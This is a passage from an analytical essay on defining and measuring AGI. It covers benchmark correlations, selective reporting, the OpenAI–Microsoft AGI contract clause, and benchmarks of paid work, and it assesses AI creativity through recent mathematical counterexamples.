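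But removing the time trend doesn't correct for differences in company budgets, which can be large even between models released on the same day. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. More parameters could give a model a broader ability to solve problems, or room to store more separate skills. An experiment would be better evidence than correlations. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, give one extra training in mathematics, and see whether it also improved at law or planning.

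Even if the scores predict each other, the cause of the correlations matters for untested tasks. Correlations produced by a general ability should extend to tasks that developers have ignored, whereas correlations produced by separate investments should hold only where companies have invested. Companies have probably also neglected the tasks that benchmarks leave out.

A common factor would also not show whether a model is at human level, because it describes how individuals' scores on different tests vary together, not how well any one individual does. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a law exam and 5, 10, 15 and 20 on a test of running a project. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but if people average 75 on both tests, the best model is above the human average in law and far below it in running projects. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have found a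 general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, none of which is close to human level on an exam.

### Results that don't join up

Small doubts add up over a long argument, but Reynolds points out a different problem, which is that the separate pieces of evidence may not connect at all. He writes it as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and "Warr" means that there is enough evidence for an inference. Having enough evidence for each inference separately doesn't mean there is enough to chain them. They can be chained only if the conclusion of C₁ and the premise of C₂ are about the same system, population of tasks, conditions, outcome and period.

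His main example is a legal assistant. A developer shows that its model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. A law firm shows that its lawyers write sound memos using a product built on that model. Both studies concern "legal work", but the benchmark didn't test a product that searches for cases, and the firm studied only one product, so its results can't show that benchmark scores predict the quality of memos. The firm doesn't need the benchmark to justify its decision.

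Reynolds adds invented results to show how narrow the firm's conclusion would have to be. In these results, 1 in 200 memos on termination clauses has a serious defect after lawyers review them, compared with 18 in 200 on reasonable notice. Both topics are employment law, so a single score for employment law would mix a safe use with an unsafe one. In a real example of such a gap, companies advertised that the way legal research tools worked kept them free of made-up content, but an evaluation by Magesh and others later found made-up content in more than 17% of queries.

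Reynolds applies the argument to AGI using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the theory that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well with the theory that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits both the theory that a system has general ability and the theory that it only does well on short tasks in familiar formats. Adding a fifth short task in a familiar format wouldn't help testers choose between these theories, however different its subject. They would have to vary the length or format, for example by giving the system a law task that lasts a month.

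This is a strong objection to the usual practice of counting domains, but not to all general conclusions. Reynolds accepts that evidence can accumulate. If benchmark profiles predicted performance on professional tasks across several independently built systems, and performance on those tasks predicted results in real offices, then inferring office results from benchmark profiles would be sound for those systems and offices.

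### Who chooses the tests

A company that announces AGI can also choose which scores to report. Suppose 20 benchmarks together represent half of all mental tasks, and a system meets the human standard on 12 of them. The full results give c = 0.5 and s = 0.6, so the system can do between 30% and 80% of all mental tasks. But suppose the company reports only ten of the benchmarks, including nine that the system passed. A reader who treats these ten as a fair sample of all mental tasks will conclude that the system can do about 90% of them.

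The bound still holds here if the reader uses the right coverage. Ten benchmarks represent only a quarter of the tasks, so c = 0.25 and the true share is between 22.5% and 97.5%. Selection misleads people who assume that the missing results would resemble the published ones.

The choice of definition, like the choice of tests, can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held up under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning. Under an economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones concludes that whoever sets the definition decides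 when AGI can be said to have arrived, which affects company valuations and regulation. He proposes recording who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it.

He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another assessor might reach different verdicts. His verdict on efficient learning predates Astra's results. But his point about definitions doesn't depend on the individual scores.

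When OpenAI launched Astra, it highlighted the higher ARC-AGI-3 score and reported no result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). A missing result isn't evidence of a bad one, but GDPval is closer than a puzzle game to the economic work in OpenAI's definition of AGI. OpenAI also published unflattering numbers, including 41.4% on AutomationBench. The best protection against selective reporting would be for an independent group to publish the list of tests and pass marks before the model exists.

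### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Some researchers would prefer to stop inferring an underlying ability altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- **Generality:** a system should do well across many tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains the scores.

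They keep only generality, and define it as the expected performance of a model M on a task t drawn from a distribution Q:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], for t drawn from Q

where f_M(t) is the model's performance on the task, from 0 to 1. They illustrate the idea with robots that have to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that handball and badminton are the only important games will build a robot that fails at polo. An engineer who aims for a good average over all three can succeed without any theory of "athletic intelligence".

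Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence tests by showing that models which do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't necessarily do better on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Both this result and the high correlations that Epoch AI found can be right, because models several years apart differ on nearly every test, while models of a similar age can rank differently from one test to the next.

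Their definition is clearer than most, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is really intelligent. But as with Majumdar's definition, someone must specify the distribution of tasks. Dhar and colleagues also prove that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the uncertainty about performance on new tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would reduce it about tenfold. The proof assumes that the tested tasks are randomly sampled from Q, and existing benchmarks don't sample tasks this way.

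They recognise that two systems can have the same average score even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. They therefore propose a second measure, Γ = 1/S, where S is how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. A high Γ means the system reliably does the easier tasks and fails beyond a certain difficulty. Γ can be misleading on its own. A system that does every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it has a Γ of about 1.22, while one that does every task up to difficulty 4 has a Γ of about 0.43. The second system can do everything the first can and more, but its Γ is about a third as high. Γ is therefore useful mainly for comparing systems of similar overall ability.

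### Astra against the proposed tests of AGI

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model against tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, from Alan Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI. As direct evidence, it listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores and several results from OpenAI. The OpenAI results include the scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and OSWorld 2.0, as well as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

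The society's table has no results from Astra for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, or for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain through its design. For both tests, the table relies on earlier GPT models, so in Reynolds's terms the evidence is about a different system. Astra could probably pass an imitation game that GPT-4.5 passed, but a newer model isn't always better at pretending to be human, especially if its developer has trained it to be open about being an AI. Designers can't trace most outputs of a large neural network back to its design, so almost any such model might pass the Lovelace Test on a loose reading.

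The society also mentions older proposals such as the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid to do. None of the scores it lists for Astra comes from either test.

Most of the direct scores don't give a value for s either. The society cites a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 but none for AutomationBench, so a reader can't tell whether an office worker would score above or below Astra's 41.4%.

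The comparison also includes Marcus and Brundage's list of ten tasks. They set the threshold for strong evidence of generality at completing eight or more. If the tasks have equal weights and a system has passed all five that it was tested on, its true share is between 50% and 100%. Showing that it met the threshold would require testing it on at least three more.

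## Economically valuable work as the measure

Any definition based on a share of tasks needs a way to weight those tasks, and researchers haven't agreed on one. The labour market already provides one, because employers pay more for some work than for other work. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses it in defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

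The charter's definition is stricter than "human-level" in several ways. A system must outperform people, not just match them, and it must be highly autonomous, which rules out one that needs supervision for three hours. The charter also doesn't limit the work to what a person can do at a computer, so read literally it includes nursing and roofing.

"Most" could refer to workers or to wages. Imagine an economy with 60 care workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 managers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms every manager and no care worker can do only 40% of the jobs, but those jobs pay 69% of the wages. It would count as AGI if work were weighted by pay, but not if each worker counted equally.

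The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar measure in his 2005 paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*. To pass his "employment test", AI programs must do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress. "Acceptably" is a lower standard than the charter's "outperform". But Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each job. The charter has no such condition, and its plural "systems" could describe a thousand narrow programs that together do most paid work.

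### The contract with Microsoft

The charter's definition became part of a contract in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, but Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The agreement became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it put the charter's wording in the singular, "a highly autonomous system", which seems to rule out the thousand narrow programs.

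A later agreement reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. They described AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's definition, not a replacement. Microsoft was targeting a similar sum in early 2023, a $92 billion return on its early investments, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

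A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of generality. A program that only designed drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do almost any job might earn very little if several companies sold equally good ones and competed on price. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so the parties could still have disagreed over a forecast of what a system would earn.

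In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) listed what depended on the panel's verdict. The following April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that no longer depended on it.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
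| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers through other clouds | Not until AGI, with some exceptions | Allowed |

An independent panel made sense because both companies had a financial interest in the answer. A verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments, so OpenAI had a reason to make one and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were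 supposed to decide.

They never had to. Under the April 2026 terms, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that both the AGI clause and the panel were gone. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also published new principles for the company that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). So when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" five months later, the published terms attached no consequences to the phrase. A formal declaration a year earlier could have cost Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft would have wanted to know exactly what OpenAI meant.

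### The case for measuring work

The economic definition is still attractive even though the contract no longer uses it. Governments already record how many people do each job and what they earn, so AI companies don't have to decide how much each job should count. Testers also don't need a theory of the mind. A year of good bookkeeping is direct evidence that a system can do bookkeeping, whereas a card-sorting test is evidence only if card sorting predicts bookkeeping ability.

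The measure is also tied to the consequences that make people care about AGI. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, notes that most of the effects people expect from AI involve things that humans do for pay. Scientific research, cyberattacks and misinformation are all examples. A government preparing for unemployment or faster economic growth would learn more from a reliable estimate of the work AI can do than from its IQ score.

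Wages are a poor guide to how much intelligence a task needs. One of the essay's examples is planning a child's summer, which involves finding out what the child likes, checking which camps have places, and fitting everything around the schedules of friends, relatives and carers. Wage statistics don't count this work when a parent does it unpaid, but they would if the parent hired an assistant to do it.

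The essay also distinguishes having the skills for a job from getting the job. People may prefer a human therapist, or want to know that a human sang a song. If customers refuse a machine whose advice is as good as a therapist's, it's unclear whether the machine has failed to outperform the therapist or whether customers are paying partly for a human. Employment figures alone can't resolve this, because they show which workers employers chose, not what the machines could have done.

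### Value before or after the economy adjusts

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius objects that the work in the definition changes over time. If machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable, and people mostly switch to something else. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that most of their descendants would not farm, and that some would be financial controllers or rheumatologists. Togelius also points out that a language model sent back to that time would have little economic use, since it can't milk cows or harvest wheat. The same system could therefore meet the definition in one century but not in another.

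Mechanised farming shows how much the measure depends on which year's economy is used. Suppose that 80 of every 100 workers farm, that everyone earns the same, and that machines then take over 90% of the farm work. The machines do 72% of all work as measured by the old economy. The displaced workers find other jobs, and farming shrinks to 3% of the economy. The same machines do 2.7% of all work as measured by the new economy. The second figure alone would make farm machinery seem not to have been very important.

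To estimate how much a technology will change, it is better to measure the value of work before the economy adjusts to it. If software did every desk job almost for free, desk work might shrink to a small part of the economy, and most wages would go to people who work with their hands. If value were measured at that point, the software would fail a test based on "most economically valuable work" because automating desk work had reduced its share of the economy.

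Valuing work before it is automated can instead classify machines as AGI that nobody would call AGI. Together, a self-driving harvester and a milking robot could do much of the paid work of 1800. Ordinary software might gradually automate more than half of today's tasks over fifty years, and it would seem strange to say that AGI arrived on the day the total passed 50%.

Togelius goes further and calls it "preposterous" to claim that a technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. That conclusion was safe for earlier machines, which couldn't learn new jobs. It is less safe for a machine that can learn new jobs as quickly as the people it displaced, because it could compete for the invented work too. Nilsson wanted this kind of teachable system. Testing a system on a fixed list of existing jobs can't establish whether it is teachable in this way, so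 the economic definition needs either a date for its list of jobs or some test of learning.

### How three benchmarks sample paid work

No one can try a system in every job, so testers give it samples of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, Mercor's APEX-Agents, and the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI all sample work other than programming. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the three.

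| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Design, video and other multimedia | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law |
| Origin of tasks | Experts devised them | Finished freelance projects | Experts devised them, then made them harder for AI |
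| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a freelancer's | An AI checks the result against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

GDPval has the widest range. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and picked occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

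The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had already paid for on the freelance platform Upwork, at an average price of about $600. In one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Much of the work is multimedia because the index's designers accepted only projects whose results a judge could look at or listen to.

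The tasks in APEX-Agents are shorter, but the relevant files are harder to find. A legal task might be to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, using files mixed in with material on another client and on privacy laws outside Europe. About 90% of the tasks need only a text answer.

In all three, the system gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in its result. It can't ask the client what they meant or respond to feedback on a draft, and it doesn't need to know the company's strategy or policies. Brand and Burnham therefore don't think that even very high scores would show that AI could do whole jobs, though they expect systems that score higher to be more useful. They expect professionals to do less of the work by hand and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

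Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sharply since the benchmark came out in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Better harnesses might explain some of the rise, since early agents had a one-hour time limit and lacked much of the software they needed. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers had extended the limit and installed more programs.

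GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74% on GDPval, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 30% on APEX-Agents. Both models are several releases old, so the figures probably understate what AI can do now. OpenAI did not report a GDPval score when it launched Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, but its AI judge compares models only with each other, so the results don't show how any of them compares with a professional.

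Human level on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is below 100%, because both count how often the AI's work is at least as good as one particular person's. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, for a score of 74%. If two equally good professionals were compared and also tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%. By this measure, GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead of the professionals on these tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, two equally good freelancers would each score at least 50%, so a score of 41.3% is much closer to human level than it looks.

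The freelancers used for comparison were also fairly experienced, since each had worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork. But the scores don't show how bad the failures are. A client can easily fix a slightly clumsy animation, but might lose days over a file that won't open.

### Which occupations the tests reach

These three benchmarks are a small part of the tests developers use. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total and include GDPval and the nine examples then available from the Remote Labor Index.

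Wang and colleagues compared the tasks with O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. O\*NET sorts occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. It also lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information or working with computers, which Wang and colleagues call skills. They had GPT-5 match each of 10,288 sampled tasks to the job families and skills it involved. People checked some of the matches and agreed with about 90% of those they checked.

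The benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the skills. These percentages match simple counts of 13 out of 23 job families and 35 out of 41 skills, where a single example is enough to count a whole family as covered. The nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index cover five families (21.7%), but nine projects are too few to be a fair test of five branches of the economy. The figures therefore can't serve as the coverage c in a bound on what a system can do, because c requires weighting tasks by importance.

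The distribution of the examples is more informative. Most are in the computer and mathematical job family, which has 7.6% of US employment. Other families in which people do most of their work on computers get very little attention.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
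| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column is based on 19,179 examples, so 0.3% means fewer than 60 for all legal work. APEX-Agents, which wasn't among the 43 benchmarks, has since added some corporate law. Neglecting management is a more serious problem for the economic definition, because managers are well paid and so account for a large share of wages.

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Their designers concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues estimate at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighting each job by the skill's importance to it. Very few benchmark examples involve interacting with other people, although most jobs do. The 85.4% also includes skills that O\*NET describes so broadly that a digital task can count towards them even when many workers use them physically.

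Wang and colleagues also measured how complicated a task an agent could finish alone. They broke records of agents at work into steps, calculated the success rate SR(k) on tasks with k steps, and set a required rate H:

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

If an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks and 60% of three-step tasks, and the user requires an 80% success rate, its autonomy level is two. Success fell sharply as the number of steps grew, even in software engineering. The records are from before March 2026, so the levels are out of date. Even so, a manager deciding what to delegate would find such a limit more useful than an average score.

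### The argument from what the tests leave out

These gaps are the basis for a general argument against inferring AGI from benchmarks of paid work:

1. Testers choose tasks that are digital, fully specified and easy to grade, and these features make the tasks likely to be automatable.
2. Choosing tasks this way removes or thins out creativity, manual dexterity and learning online, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience while in use.
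3. Creativity, manual dexterity and learning online belong to human general intelligence.
4. Therefore high scores on these tasks do not show that general intelligence is near.

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* makes much of this case, although it leaves physical jobs aside. It argues that benchmarks measure what is easy to measure, and lists judgement, creativity, and learning on the job among the abilities they miss. A support specialist at a software company, for example, has to keep learning about new features and bugs and know when to ask a colleague for help. This example suggests that the missing abilities matter for the charter's definition too, because employers pay for all of them. But the charter would weight them by wages, regardless of how central they are to human intelligence.

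There is good evidence that testers select tasks in this way. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks favour work that designers can easily describe in words and check. The small share of legal tasks supports this conclusion, since legal work is mostly digital and testers still included little of it. But Wang and colleagues inferred the designers' motives from this pattern. Another plausible explanation is that most people who build AI benchmarks know how to program, and few have practised law or run a department.

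The three benchmarks of paid work fit the description less well. All are digital and give complete instructions at the start, but grading is neither quick nor cheap for a GDPval report, which takes at least two experts, or a freelance animation, which takes three. APEX-Agents comes closest to automatic grading, but someone still had to write the list of facts.

Tasks that are easy to grade can still be hard to do, so they are not necessarily easy to automate. They are, however, easier to train on, because a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. The essay quotes a joke by Jack Morris, an AI researcher, that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. A proof is digital, its goal is exact and a computer can check it, but this was still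 one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

Some easily graded tasks can't be used for this kind of training. Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A bank statement would show the result, but the system would have to find an idea, hire people, avoid fraud and decide when to change course, and each attempt might take a year. Luck would also affect the result. Easy grading makes a task automatable mainly when attempts are also cheap and quick.

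Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that many tasks are real, and that testers chose some because they were hard for AI. Clients paid for every project in the Remote Labor Index, and the first agents failed more than 97% of them. Reviewers of APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder. If testers had picked tasks AI could already do, the early scores would have been much higher.

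This reply refutes the claim that the tasks were easy for AI when testers chose them, but not the claim that they are unrepresentative. The Remote Labor Index includes only real projects with complete instructions and a result that a judge could see or hear. A project in which the client repeatedly changed their mind would be just as real, but the index would leave out those conversations. Making the APEX-Agents tasks harder doesn't solve this problem either, because a difficult two-hour task still doesn't require remembering last month's mistakes. It may even make the scores underestimate performance on ordinary two-hour tasks, and Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how far the changes made the tasks unlike normal work.

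The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is consistent both with digital, well-specified projects being unusually easy to automate and with AI improving quickly at everything. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could draw tasks at random from the O\*NET descriptions of a few occupations, including tasks that are vague or depend on colleagues, and pay experts to judge the results, however long that took. If models did as well on these as on the usual benchmark tasks from the same occupations, the way testers choose tasks would matter much less than critics think.

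Until someone does this, we can defend the first premise only as the claim that testers favour tasks with features that probably make work easier to automate, even when the tasks are hard. That is enough to make a high score an unreliable estimate of performance on the rest of a job.

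## Creativity

The argument that benchmarks of paid work leave out human abilities begins with creativity, the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable. A random string of letters is almost certainly new but worthless, while a photocopy of a good poem has value but isn't new.

Something can be new to its maker or new to everyone. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called the first psychological creativity and the second historical creativity. A child who notices by herself that adding successive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) is psychologically creative, even though the ancient Greeks knew it.

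Nearly everyone is creative in the first sense, so that sense fits a claim about human-level ability better. But this kind of creativity is hard to establish in a language model. The child almost certainly hasn't read any number theory, whereas a model's training data may have included any published idea. Researchers who want firm evidence therefore look for results that are new to everyone, which few people ever produce.

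Boden also described three ways of being creative:

- combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poem that compares a marriage to a siege
- exploring a known space of possibilities, for instance by composing a new fugue that follows the usual rules
- transforming the space by changing one of its rules, as nineteenth-century mathematicians did when they gave up Euclid's rule about parallel lines and found new geometries

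### Creative work in the benchmarks

Benchmarks of paid work include creative jobs. The Remote Labor Index, for example, has design, animation and music projects, but its grading gives little credit for novelty. Suppose a café asks for a two-colour logo with a coffee cup. The most original designer might persuade the owner to drop the cup, but a judge who compares the result with the brief would mark it down. The index also counts only whether the AI's work is at least as good as a freelancer's, so an award-winning logo that follows the brief gets the same credit as one that merely matches the freelancer's.

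Judges also look at each project separately. If 100 cafés received almost the same logo, and each judge thought it was as good as the freelancer's, the system would score 100%. That score would fairly measure what each café was paying for, but it wouldn't show whether the system could produce a second idea.

Tests of mental abilities have a similar gap. *Humanitas ex machina* objects that creativity isn't on Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties.

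### The unit distance conjecture

Some of the best evidence that AI can produce something new to everyone comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine dots to explain the problem. A line of nine dots with one-inch gaps has eight pairs exactly an inch apart, while a three-by-three grid with the same gaps has twelve.

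Erdős showed in 1946 that a finer, carefully scaled grid does slightly better for large numbers of points, and he believed that nothing could do much better. He conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs among n points eventually stays below n^(1+δ) as n grows. The model disproved this by showing that for some fixed δ above zero, arrangements reach n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

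Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more elaborate number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly like this:

1. Choose a number system whose elements form a regular grid in a space with many coordinates, each of them a complex number.
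2. Find many elements that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate.
3. Keep only the grid points inside a bounded region.
4. Keep one coordinate of each point, which turns it into a point on a plane. Any two points that differed by an element from step 2 are now exactly 1 apart.
5. Repeat this with larger and larger number systems, so that the number of such pairs grows fast enough to break the conjecture.

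People chose the problem and checked the answer. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), an employee ran the model and two others verified the proof. The model produced the proof in one attempt, without human help, and people then used another AI tool to improve the explanation. Alon and eight other outside mathematicians simplified the argument and added references to earlier work that the model hadn't credited.

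This is mainly combination in Boden's terms, because the number theory already existed and the new step was to apply it to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". According to Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof.

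That may be true, but it is easier to say in hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed. He had thought of using larger and larger number systems but considered this a "very scary" approach that often doesn't work.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, stated in its general form in 1939, is about rules that move every point in space to another point using only polynomials, which are expressions made by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a rule stretches space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, and another polynomial rule can reverse it.

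In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map he had found with Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. A short calculation confirms this, but the map would have been very hard to find by trial and error. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that a map of this complexity has to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, while each of its three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

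How much humans contributed is less clear here. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem, but Alpöge's prompts weren't public at the time, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in September in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of AI.

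The result looks most like exploration, since the space of polynomial rules was familiar and the difficulty was finding the right one. It may also have involved combination if the model started from a geometric idea.

Some mathematicians doubted how valuable the result was. Mathew said "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why the example works, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Within days, the mathematician David Speyer supplied part of that explanation by showing that the rule sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao (2026) extended the idea to every higher dimension in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, with help from Claude on the proofs. The counterexample therefore led to new understanding, although people supplied much of it.

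### The invariant subspace problem

A linear transformation of a space with finitely many complex coordinates always maps at least one line into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Mathematicians use such lines to break complicated transformations into simpler parts. The invariant subspace problem is the similar question of whether, in infinitely many dimensions, every bounded transformation must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. A bounded transformation is one that never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor.

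In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built transformations with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, but only in spaces that have lengths and no general notion of angle. It remained unknown whether such transformations exist in Hilbert spaces, which have both. In December 2026 Anthropic released a Hilbert-space counterexample that an internal Claude model had built from small linked blocks.

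Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the formal proof passed three proof-checking programs. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of the construction for human readers.

This result fits exploration best. Enflo and Read had already shown that such transformations exist in neighbouring spaces, and the model found one in a space where nobody else had. The transformation is an important addition to the theory but didn't require changes to its basic concepts.

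### Stories, research ideas and sameness

A story can't be checked the way a mathematical construction can, because its value depends on its readers. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those by people working alone. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without them.

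*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with trained writers at imitating well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the AI had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI's once the researchers had trained it further on an author's complete works. This is good evidence of skill at writing in a given style, but we can infer little from it about whether AI could invent a style worth imitating.

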